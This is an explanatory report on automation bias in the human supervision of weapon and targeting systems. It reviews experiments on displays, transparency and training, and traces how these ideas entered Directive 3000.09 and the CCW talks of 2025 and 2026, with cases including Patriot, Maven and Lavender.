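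## Which designs and training reduce the errors

After the shootdowns in Iraq and the Gulf, the US Army and Navy changed displays, rules and training, but no one has published a comparison of crews with and without the changes. Researchers have made such comparisons in simulators, mostly with students and civilian pilots. A fair comparison has to count how often operators reject good advice and accept bad advice.

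### Showing the situation instead of an action

Software can recommend an action, or it can report the situation and leave the operator to choose. In 1990 Crocoll and Coury compared the two in an aircraft identification task. Some participants saw the computer's assessment of the aircraft, some saw its recommendation, and some saw both. All three displays helped about equally when the computer was right. When it was wrong, participants who had seen only the assessment did least badly.

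*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) found a similar pattern with pilots. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the icing condition, and nine had a display of commands for responding to it. Pilots flew better with accurate information from either display than with no aid, but worse with inaccurate information. The harm was greatest with commands and with unfamiliar icing conditions.

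Operators have a reason to look at the data when the system gives them an assessment and leaves them to work out the response. This design alone would not have saved the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, because Patriot already gave its crew an assessment and left the action to them. The display would also have had to show the evidence behind that assessment in time for the crew to read it.

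### Showing how sure the software is

Operators cannot tell from an overall reliability figure which cases to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that continually updated a decision aid's confidence in its own assessment. Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid for in-flight icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw the updates. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

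Showing operators the software's confidence helps only if that confidence tends to be lower when the software is wrong. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad, so its confidence might have been high when it misidentified the Tornado as one.

### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a model of what software should show its operator. They based it on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence department, describes its levels:

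1. what the system is doing, including its goal and proposed action;
2. why, including the constraints and risks it has weighed;
3. what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

At the first level, for instance, software might propose sending a particular boat to search an area. At the second level, it would add that this boat is the fastest available. At the third, it would add that the boat should arrive in 12 minutes but that fog might delay it.

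*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people playing the operator of several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a second. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays.

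| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong | Good decisions per eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

The percentages come from Bhaskara's review, and the last column is calculated from them (with the plan only, 5 × 0.76 + 3 × 0.55 ≈ 5.5). Showing reasons improved both kinds of decision, while showing uncertainty mainly helped people reject wrong plans. Participants did not take longer or report a higher workload. However, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the plan was wrong. In service, one faulty sensor could corrupt both the recommendation and the reasons for it.

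Giving operators more information does not always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 people guide a simulated convoy while they watched for threats and answered messages. Software recommended 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants could catch the errors by using a commander's messages about whether there was activity in the area.

Participants who saw only the recommendation accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. Those who also saw a reason, such as dense fog, accepted 1.14, but those who saw both the reason and the age of the report accepted 2.65. The reason gave participants something to compare with the commander's message. The age was harder to use because fog reported an hour ago may or may not have lifted. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged complacency.

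In a second experiment, participants could also see hazards on the alternative route, and the reasons then had little effect on complacency. Reasons may therefore help most when operators have little other information. Neither experiment tested decisions under time pressure, because the simulation paused while participants decided.

In the five studies Bhaskara reviewed, people tended to perform better when the system showed its reasons, but the effects of showing further information were mixed. In one study, predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. In another, people who saw predictions used more fuel than people who saw only reasons. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its expected result, but nobody had tested this when Bhaskara wrote the review.

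### When explanations persuade

Explanations have worked less well in research on AI advice. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several forms of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations saved time, but they did not reduce people's reliance on wrong advice and sometimes increased it. *Does explaining AI decision-making mitigate bias and improve accuracy?* (Fischer, 2024) reports on a University of Michigan study in which biased AI models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explaining the models' reasoning did not prevent the drop.

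In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants. They concluded that a system's explanations may make it more acceptable to users but often fail to improve their decisions. Explanations that were too technical, too demanding or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

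An explanation can raise people's scores without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but the paper cautions against concluding that people got better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, agreeing with it more often will improve people's results on average, but it does not help when the AI is wrong.

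The same persuasive effect can help counter algorithm aversion. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer before they saw the AI's. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, 76.7 per cent of those with no experience of AI switched after reading a written explanation, compared with 51.1 per cent of those with experience, which was about the average for the whole experiment.

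*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied less on the AI, while people who used its explanations said they relied on it more. Evidence and explanations may therefore affect reliance differently, but these are correlations, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to look at the evidence.

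These results are easier to reconcile with the convoy and vehicle experiments if explanations help mainly by giving people something to check. The convoy guides knew something the software had missed, and its reason showed them where it conflicted with what they knew. A clinician who sees only the same scan as the AI has no other information to check the explanation against. Checking also takes effort, and in five maze experiments with 731 people, reliance on wrong advice depended on how hard the maze and the explanation were, and on how much money a correct answer earned. Romeo and Conti accordingly recommend explanations that encourage users to verify the advice themselves.

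### Dividing the work

Billings preferred automation that waits for approval over automation that acts unless someone vetoes it. In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared both designs and fully manual control, using 12 people who controlled up to four simulated drones. Performance was best when the automation required approval. The sample was small, but this is one of the few direct comparisons.

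Requiring operators to approve automated actions does not guarantee informed decisions. In 2001 Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly simulated descents in which the automation proposed actions that conflicted with the pilots' goals or instructions. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they had expected. Approval also takes seconds that a missile crew may not have during a large attack.

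Operators can also take a task back from the automation for a while to stay familiar with it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with an automatic engine monitor like the one in the earlier gauge experiments. After about 40 minutes, some participants did the monitoring by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they noticed significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout. A crew cannot practise by intercepting real ballistic missiles by hand, but it could practise the task in a simulation during a quiet watch.

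Other systems shift tasks between operator and machine according to workload. In 2009 Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser gave people supervising several unmanned vehicles an automatic target recogniser that was either always on or came on only when the operator began to miss changes on a map. People noticed more changes and reported less workload when it came on only as needed than when it was always on.

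A system that takes over tasks by itself can surprise its operator and cause mode errors. In 1999, Sklar and Sarter tested a vibration that alerted pilots when a cockpit system changed mode without a command. With the vibration, pilots noticed more of these changes and reacted faster than with visual signals alone. It did not interfere with their other tasks.

It would not have helped the Patriot director in the F/A-18 case, because the mode had not just changed. A message stating that a launcher made "ready" would fire immediately might have caught the mistake, but no experiment shows how reliably operators would heed such a message.

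### Making agreement take effort

An operator who has to judge a case before seeing the computer's answer cannot copy that answer. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with three designs meant to make people think, in which they decided first, waited for the advice or had to ask for it. Among the 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants liked them less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

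Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people too attached to their own answer. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. A missile crew would also have little basis for a first judgement if the radar's computer were their only source of information.

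Jovchevski and colleagues propose two other ways of adding friction, but tested neither. A "reflection machine" displays questions, such as what else might explain the data, before the operator can act on a recommendation. A "defeater" displays a reason for doubt, which can be either a concern about the quality of the data or evidence for a different conclusion. They prefer the second kind for countering automation bias. For example, a display might note next to the label "anti-radiation missile" that the track is following a published return route for friendly aircraft.

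Reflection machines, which question operators about their choices, do not suit decisions that take seconds, and answering the questions could become a routine. Varying the questions and making them depend on earlier answers might help prevent this. In a targeting operation, the questions could come during planning or review, when there is more time. Too many defeaters (reasons to doubt a conclusion) could overload operators or lead them to ignore the warnings.

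Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right, and a defeater appears for 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. The operator sees 40 useful warnings and 95 needless ones, so only about 30 per cent of the warnings point to a mistake. They could still be worth having, since only 5 per cent of all recommendations are wrong. But an operator who learns that most warnings are needless may stop reading them, and the design then adds a step without helping to catch mistakes.

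### Training with failures

People check a machine's advice more thoroughly when they have seen it fail than when they have only been told that it can. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to use a diagnostic aid for a simulated life-support system. They warned everyone that the aid could make mistakes, but only some participants saw it make them during training. Those participants later checked significantly more of the information they needed to verify its advice, though their checking was still incomplete. The experiment was too small to establish how many wrong decisions this training would prevent.

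This supports the Army's decision to include incidents like those of 2003 in Patriot training. Crews would probably need to see several kinds of failure, because practice with one may not prepare them for another. They may also need new training whenever the system changes. Puscas points out that a weapon that continues to learn would require additional training methods to keep operators' understanding and expectations up to date.

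In Skitka's comparison of students working alone and in pairs, teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because trained people remember to check a recommendation when they see one, but no message prompts them to check when the machine misses something.

### Accountability and second operators

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people make fewer errors when they expect to answer for their performance. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, participants who were accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for a separate target-tracking task did not help. Holding military crews accountable mainly for how fast they engage is therefore unlikely to make them check more carefully.

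Accountability can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to justify their judgements gave more weight to irrelevant information. Jovchevski and colleagues add that some organisations require extensive reasons for rejecting a computer's advice, which makes it harder to disagree. If operators need no reasons to accept the advice, agreeing is safer for their careers. A fairer rule would require the same justification in both cases, but would add paperwork.

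Adding a second operator made little difference in Skitka's experiment, perhaps because partners relied on each other, as the Vincennes crew did. A second operator would probably help more by consulting a different source and reaching a conclusion before hearing the first operator's. That takes more staff and time than having two people look at the same screen.

### Matching remedies to failures

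None of these experiments tested serving weapon crews on their own system. Several of them simulated military tasks, but mostly with civilian participants. The clearest test on military personnel is the Israeli targeting study, in which more detailed information removed participants' reluctance to accept the software's targets. That remedies algorithm aversion only if the extra trust in the software was justified.

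| Failure | Remedy | Strength of evidence | Cost in time or workload | Evidence from military personnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale awareness | Short periods of manual control | Moderate: more failures noticed afterwards | Extra work during those periods | None from serving crews |
| Stale awareness | Automatic help only when workload is high | Limited: improved monitoring in a simulation | Less workload, but more mode changes to follow | None from serving crews |
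| Omission error | Accountability for accuracy | Limited: one main experiment, with students | More time spent checking | None from serving crews |
| Commission error | Assessment instead of recommended action | Fairly strong: similar results in several experiments | Operator has to work out the response | Simulated military tasks only |
| Commission error | Reasons and uncertainty | Mixed: large gains in some tasks, none or harm in others | Often none measured; ambiguous detail can mislead | Simulated military tasks only |
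| Commission error | Judgement before advice | Moderate, but can increase aversion | An extra decision each time | Cadets used this procedure, but without a comparison |
| Commission error | Failures during training | Limited: more checking in a small experiment | Training time, then more checking | Patriot crews received it; no published error rates |
| Commission error | Reflection machines and defeaters | Proposal, with no direct test | A pause for each prompt; risk of overload | None |
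| Algorithm aversion | Explanations or more detail | Moderate: people accept more correct advice, but sometimes more wrong advice too | Reading time | Israeli study, which measured approval rather than accuracy |
| Mode error | Vibration when the mode changes | Limited: good results in a flight simulator | No interference with other tasks | None from serving crews |

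## How the principles entered rules on autonomous weapons

Several official texts now set out what people who supervise autonomous weapons should have, often in words close to Billings's chain of principles, under which operators must be informed, able to monitor the machine and able to overrule it. But no treaty obliges an armed force to give its crews better displays or training.

### Directive 3000.09

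In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

To help operators make informed decisions about targets, the directive sets three conditions for the interface:

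- trained operators can readily understand it;
- it gives them feedback on the system's status;
- it provides clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

These conditions closely match the principles of being informed, monitoring and intervening. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the directive and later wrote at length about the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which suggests that the drafters knew of such accidents.

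A system can meet all three conditions and still mislead its crew. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado understood the symbol on their screen and could have held their fire. But they did not know how broad the rule behind the symbol was, and feedback on the system's status would not necessarily have revealed this.

Other provisions of the directive reflect human-factors research. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not choose new targets by itself. Operators must receive training in what a system's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts certain supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. This exemption covers much of the work of Patriot and Aegis,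 although the interface conditions still apply to such systems.

The department revised the directive on 25 January 2023. It kept the interface conditions but changed "human operator" to "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. Sari (2026), a specialist in international law, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must still make any assessment reserved to the operator. The directive binds the department, but it is a policy that the department can rewrite.

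### Training against automation bias

In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. It covers both weapons and software that advises commanders, so its scope is wider than the directive's.

Under the declaration, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". States should also implement safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

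The training clause mentions automation bias explicitly, but there is limited evidence that training reduces it. A state could comply by giving its operators a lecture, although practice with a failing system seems to work better than a warning. Training can also make the bias worse, as it did when the US Army taught Patriot crews to trust their system.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, brought the older research into the arms-control debate most directly. He reworked Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation into five levels of human supervisory control of weapons. In his chapter *Staying in the Loop* (2016), they run roughly like this:

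1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Sharkey's levels 3 and 4 match levels 5 and 6 of the older scale. He dropped that scale's distinctions between machines that report what they have done and machines that do not. These distinctions matter little after a missile strike.

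For level 1, Sharkey wants the commander to know the current situation in the target area and be able to react if it changes. The commander must also be mentally engaged in the attack, have time to deliberate and be able to abort it quickly. Sheridan and Verplank's scale described only how a person and a machine share authority. Sharkey added situation awareness and involvement, so a commander who has authority but has lost track of events does not meet his standard.

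Noel Sharkey rejects level 3 on his scale of human control, where the software selects a target and the operator must approve the attack, because an operator who only has to agree is prone to automation bias. He considers level 4 worse, because the operator has only a limited time to veto the attack and doing nothing counts as approval. He thinks level 2, where the operator chooses from a list of targets provided by the software, could be acceptable if the operator deliberates properly over the list.

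Later experiments give only partial support for rejecting level 3. The West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice, and the Israeli study found no evidence of automation bias. Sharkey's scale also does not account for a weakness in level 2, where an operator who chooses carefully from a list can still pick a wrong target if every target on it is wrong. His conditions for level 1 would be impossible to meet in most missile defence, where there is no time to deliberate.

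In 2018 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chaired, submitted his levels to the CCW expert group in Geneva as part of a proposal for regulating weapons. The levels were based on a scale devised for underwater vehicles.

### From responsibility to interfaces

States began holding informal CCW meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up the formal expert group, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 they agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained", according to Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). This makes humans responsible for an attack but does not specify what they need to know or be able to do.

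The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argued in a working paper for the expert group that experience with civilian autonomous systems could inform human control of weapons (ICRC, 2019). In 2020, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which proposed controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on the environment in which it operates, and control through human supervision.

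The first two kinds of control do not depend on anyone's vigilance. If a weapon can attack only radar installations in an empty stretch of desert for ten minutes, it can do only limited harm while its supervisor is looking elsewhere. Someone still has to set those limits well, but can do so before the attack and with less time pressure.

By 18 December 2025 the expert group had provisionally agreed on most of a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). (The abbreviation stands for the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems.) In this draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law. The draft also lists measures that states "should" take:

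- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", or fit it with a way to destroy or disable itself, or both;
- provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", with guidance and training;
- "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

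The chair had recently introduced the words "prevent and mitigate" for bias, according to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The third measure is weaker than Billings's principle of command, because a state could meet it with a weapon that no operator can stop but that destroys itself after an hour. The fourth omits feedback on what the system is doing, which Directive 3000.09 includes. An operator might understand every symbol on a display and still not learn from it that the weapon has changed mode.

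Under the draft, states "must" ensure individual accountability for the use of autonomous weapons, but only "should" give the individual an understandable interface and training. Billings objected to a similar arrangement for air traffic controllers.

The clause on automation bias is also an awkward fit for the draft, which covers weapons that select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. Most of the experiments studied people who receive advice and then decide. For an autonomous weapon, the clause would mainly apply to the commander who relies on the weapon's past performance when activating it, and to any supervisor who might stop it. The draft does not cover systems that recommend targets for a person to approve, although their users most resemble the participants in the experiments.

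Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign organisations, wanted these measures to be binding. Its statement *Box IV* (2026) treated automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control and asked the group to delete a phrase that set the measures apart from states' legal obligations. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026), issued the same day, welcomed the clause on interfaces and training because users' "functional understanding" of a system is a key part of controlling it.

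### The argument over control

The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The debate appears in the automatic, unofficial transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the system continuously. It argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission and decide to activate the system. The United Kingdom also preferred the new order and described human mechanisms as only one part of a wider set of controls.

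Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" might be read to include a machine's control over itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise recommended attaching "human" to both words. Norway was very sceptical of the new word order and called the existing phrase a major concession already, but it would consider the change if the rest of the text preserved the substance of human control.

The more important dispute was about what a person must be able to do after activating a weapon. The chair's draft allowed direct or indirect control, as long as people determined beforehand that the attack's expected effects would be lawful. Pakistan warned that a state could satisfy this clause by making the determination in good faith, even if no one could then restrain the weapon. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation.

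Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, because threats might arrive within seconds and a person would probably be unable to intervene meaningfully. Norway understood Ireland's wording to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon. It did not think the wording required constant control. Norway also pointed out that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians can require a new judgement if circumstances change.

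Singapore's point is consistent with the research on supervisors who must take over suddenly. A crew with only a few seconds to veto an attack may be unable to use that authority. But this does not show that decisions made before activation are enough. During an hour-long defence, a supervisor may have only seconds to stop any one missile but still have time to notice that the system is misclassifying aircraft and switch it off.

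Pakistan distinguished between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A supervisor who watches a screen diligently has taken care, but lacks capacity if the screen would not reveal a mistake or the weapon cannot receive an order to stop. Much of the research on displays is about capacity in this sense.

The ICRC took a position between the two sides. It said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It regarded the listed measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary. Israel wanted states to take the measures "where appropriate", and Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. The chair had removed a limit on the number of engagements, and Norway and the ICRC wanted to restore it. Norway explained that such a limit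 would require users to reauthorise the weapon after a set number of attacks. This requirement resembles Billings's management by consent.

### What the group adopted

Delegates also disagreed about how strongly to word the clauses on bias. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must" because it considered reducing bias part of the existing duty to take precautions in an attack. Peru preferred that states act on bias in data "to the extent feasible". Some delegations wanted to move the clauses into other paragraphs, and the United States proposed wording that connected automation bias with accountability.

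On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. Armenia welcomed that the draft still included safeguards on bias, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair had deleted a paragraph restricting the manufacture and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. He explained that some states would not accept "shall", while "should" might weaken existing obligations.

The chair also made a change that received less attention. The December draft called on states to ensure that operators and the chain of command understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects. The chair said that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the new draft required only that these things "can be understood". A weapon could therefore meet the requirement even if its operators did not understand it. The A320's display at Strasbourg could be understood, but it did not alert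 the crew to their mistake.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, quotes the final description, under which an autonomous weapon is a set of components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results without an operator intervening. In the United Nations transcript from shortly before the adoption, the chair explains that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, Patriot probably remains an autonomous weapon when its crew select semi-automatic mode, because it can still fire without them.

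The new word order remained. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair lists a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to put it into practice, and measures on responsibility and accountability. He also lists a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Türkiye's statement before the adoption confirms that a limit on changes to the weapon's mission also remained.

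Türkiye named six paragraphs that used "must", including the one on legal reviews, and said the list was incomplete. It accepted these paragraphs on the understanding that they reflect existing obligations and create no new ones. It also put on record that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. These statements do not give the final wording or force of the clauses on automation bias, interfaces and deactivation. For those clauses, the December draft is a better guide to what states had been willing to consider than to what they finally agreed.

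Austria said that a few delegations had forced late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November with states giving the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The group did not receive a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and states will decide later whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The CCW works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a few states could block a stronger mandate. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called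 the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a report in The News International.

The United States favoured voluntary norms. In 2025 it argued that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was a new term that humanitarian law does not require, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. By September 2026, as Pakistan recalled in the debate, the US delegation was proposing that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before a weapon is used. The proposal is compatible with Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate judgement without saying when a person must exercise it.

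Russia said human control was important for complying with the law of war, but it wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Under this position, two states could both claim to keep human control even if one trained and tested its supervisors thoroughly and the other gave its supervisors a stop button and no training.

The states seeking a treaty included Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria held that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, and argued that differing national approaches could undermine international law. Supporters of a treaty differed in their views of control, but many wanted people to be able to act on their judgement while the weapon was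 operating.

The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". In August, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it had also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for a rule allowing others to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. With these limits, less would depend on a supervisor noticing a change in a target, such as when a bus that carried soldiers in the morning carries only civilians by the afternoon.

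Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Before the conference, the coalition had reported that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

### The principles and the texts compared

None of these texts sets a minimum standard for human performance. The ICRC defended the CCW measures partly by arguing that they were general and prescribed no specific thresholds. This flexibility makes agreement easier and allows for differences between weapons, but it also makes it hard to show that a state has failed to comply.

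Under a testable rule, a state could, for example, put crews in a simulator for a full watch, insert a few rare errors, and require the crews to notice nine out of ten and stop the weapon within a set time. The figures would have to differ between a missile battery and a slow-moving drone. States might also refuse to share the results, since these would reveal weaknesses to an enemy. During the September debate, Utrecht University proposed a more modest rule that states keep records, such as operational logs, so that they could reconstruct what a weapon had done. Logs would help investigators but cannot show what an operator noticed.

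In the table, "directive" means Directive 3000.09, which binds only the US Department of Defense, and "declaration" means the Political Declaration. "CCW draft" means the December 2025 text, and "CCW report" means the report adopted in September 2026. Neither CCW text is a treaty.

| Principle | What is required | What is only encouraged | What is missing | Could compliance be measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
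| The operator is informed | Directive: an understandable interface with feedback on status. CCW report: people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects | CCW draft: understandable interfaces and training | A duty to show doubtful inputs or how close the system is to its limits | Yes, by freezing a simulation and asking operators what is happening |
| The operator can monitor | Directive: feedback on status | CCW draft: training in the weapon's capabilities and limitations | Limits on workload and the length of a watch; a duty to show mode changes | Yes, by counting how many rare errors crews notice during a full watch |
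| The operator can intervene | Directive: clear procedures for deactivation | Declaration: ability to disengage or deactivate. CCW draft: timely deactivation or self-destruction | A time limit; proof that the operator would know when to act | Yes, by timing crews from the first sign of an error until the weapon stops |
| The operator resists automation bias | Nothing that names the bias | Declaration: training. CCW draft: prevention and mitigation "as much as possible" | A definition, an acceptable error rate, and any check on algorithm aversion | Yes, if testers know which advice is right and operators have a way to find out |
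| A person exercises judgement | Directive: "appropriate levels". CCW report: control and human judgement | CCW draft: specific measures to achieve it | A minimum standard for the quality of the judgement | Only partly: records show that a person decided, but not how well they understood the situation |

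## Whether human control can work in AI-assisted targeting

The CCW draft does not cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The United States used such software, the Maven Smart System, in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was ten times what had been possible before they had it.

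### Maven in the war against Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

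The Maven Smart System puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box round each possible target. When a user selects one, the system proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. Language models, supplied so far by Anthropic, help users query the data and develop courses of action. A person is still in the loop, but the system does much of the work of gathering and analysing information and narrowing the choice.

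In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The exercises support the claim about speed, but CSIS gives no error rates or review times to support the claim about quality.

How commanders used Maven in Iran is also only partly known. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called the extent of its use unclear, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss its performance with Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days and called all of them legitimate, according to the Arms Control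 Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. None of these accounts reports how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that Maven included it among the recommended targets. They also said that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

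If this account is right, a reviewer who compared the recommendation with the military's own records would have found that they matched. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed a separate source, such as a recent photograph or a map of schools. The Patriot operators of 2003 had the same difficulty when a second radar seemed to confirm a missile.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so most of what is known about Maven's part comes from anonymous sources. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person may not have had the time or information to decide differently.

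### Lavender and Gospel

Israel has used two recommendation systems in Gaza, Gospel mainly for buildings and Lavender for people suspected of being militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said the main check was whether the target was male, although they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

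The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They cite a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin and attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

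These explanations are compatible, since commanders could have accepted a 10 per cent error rate and officers could also have hurried. The figure of 20 seconds is one officer's description of his own work, so it is poor evidence of an average. Records of when each reviewer opened and approved a file would help settle the dispute, but Israel has not released any.

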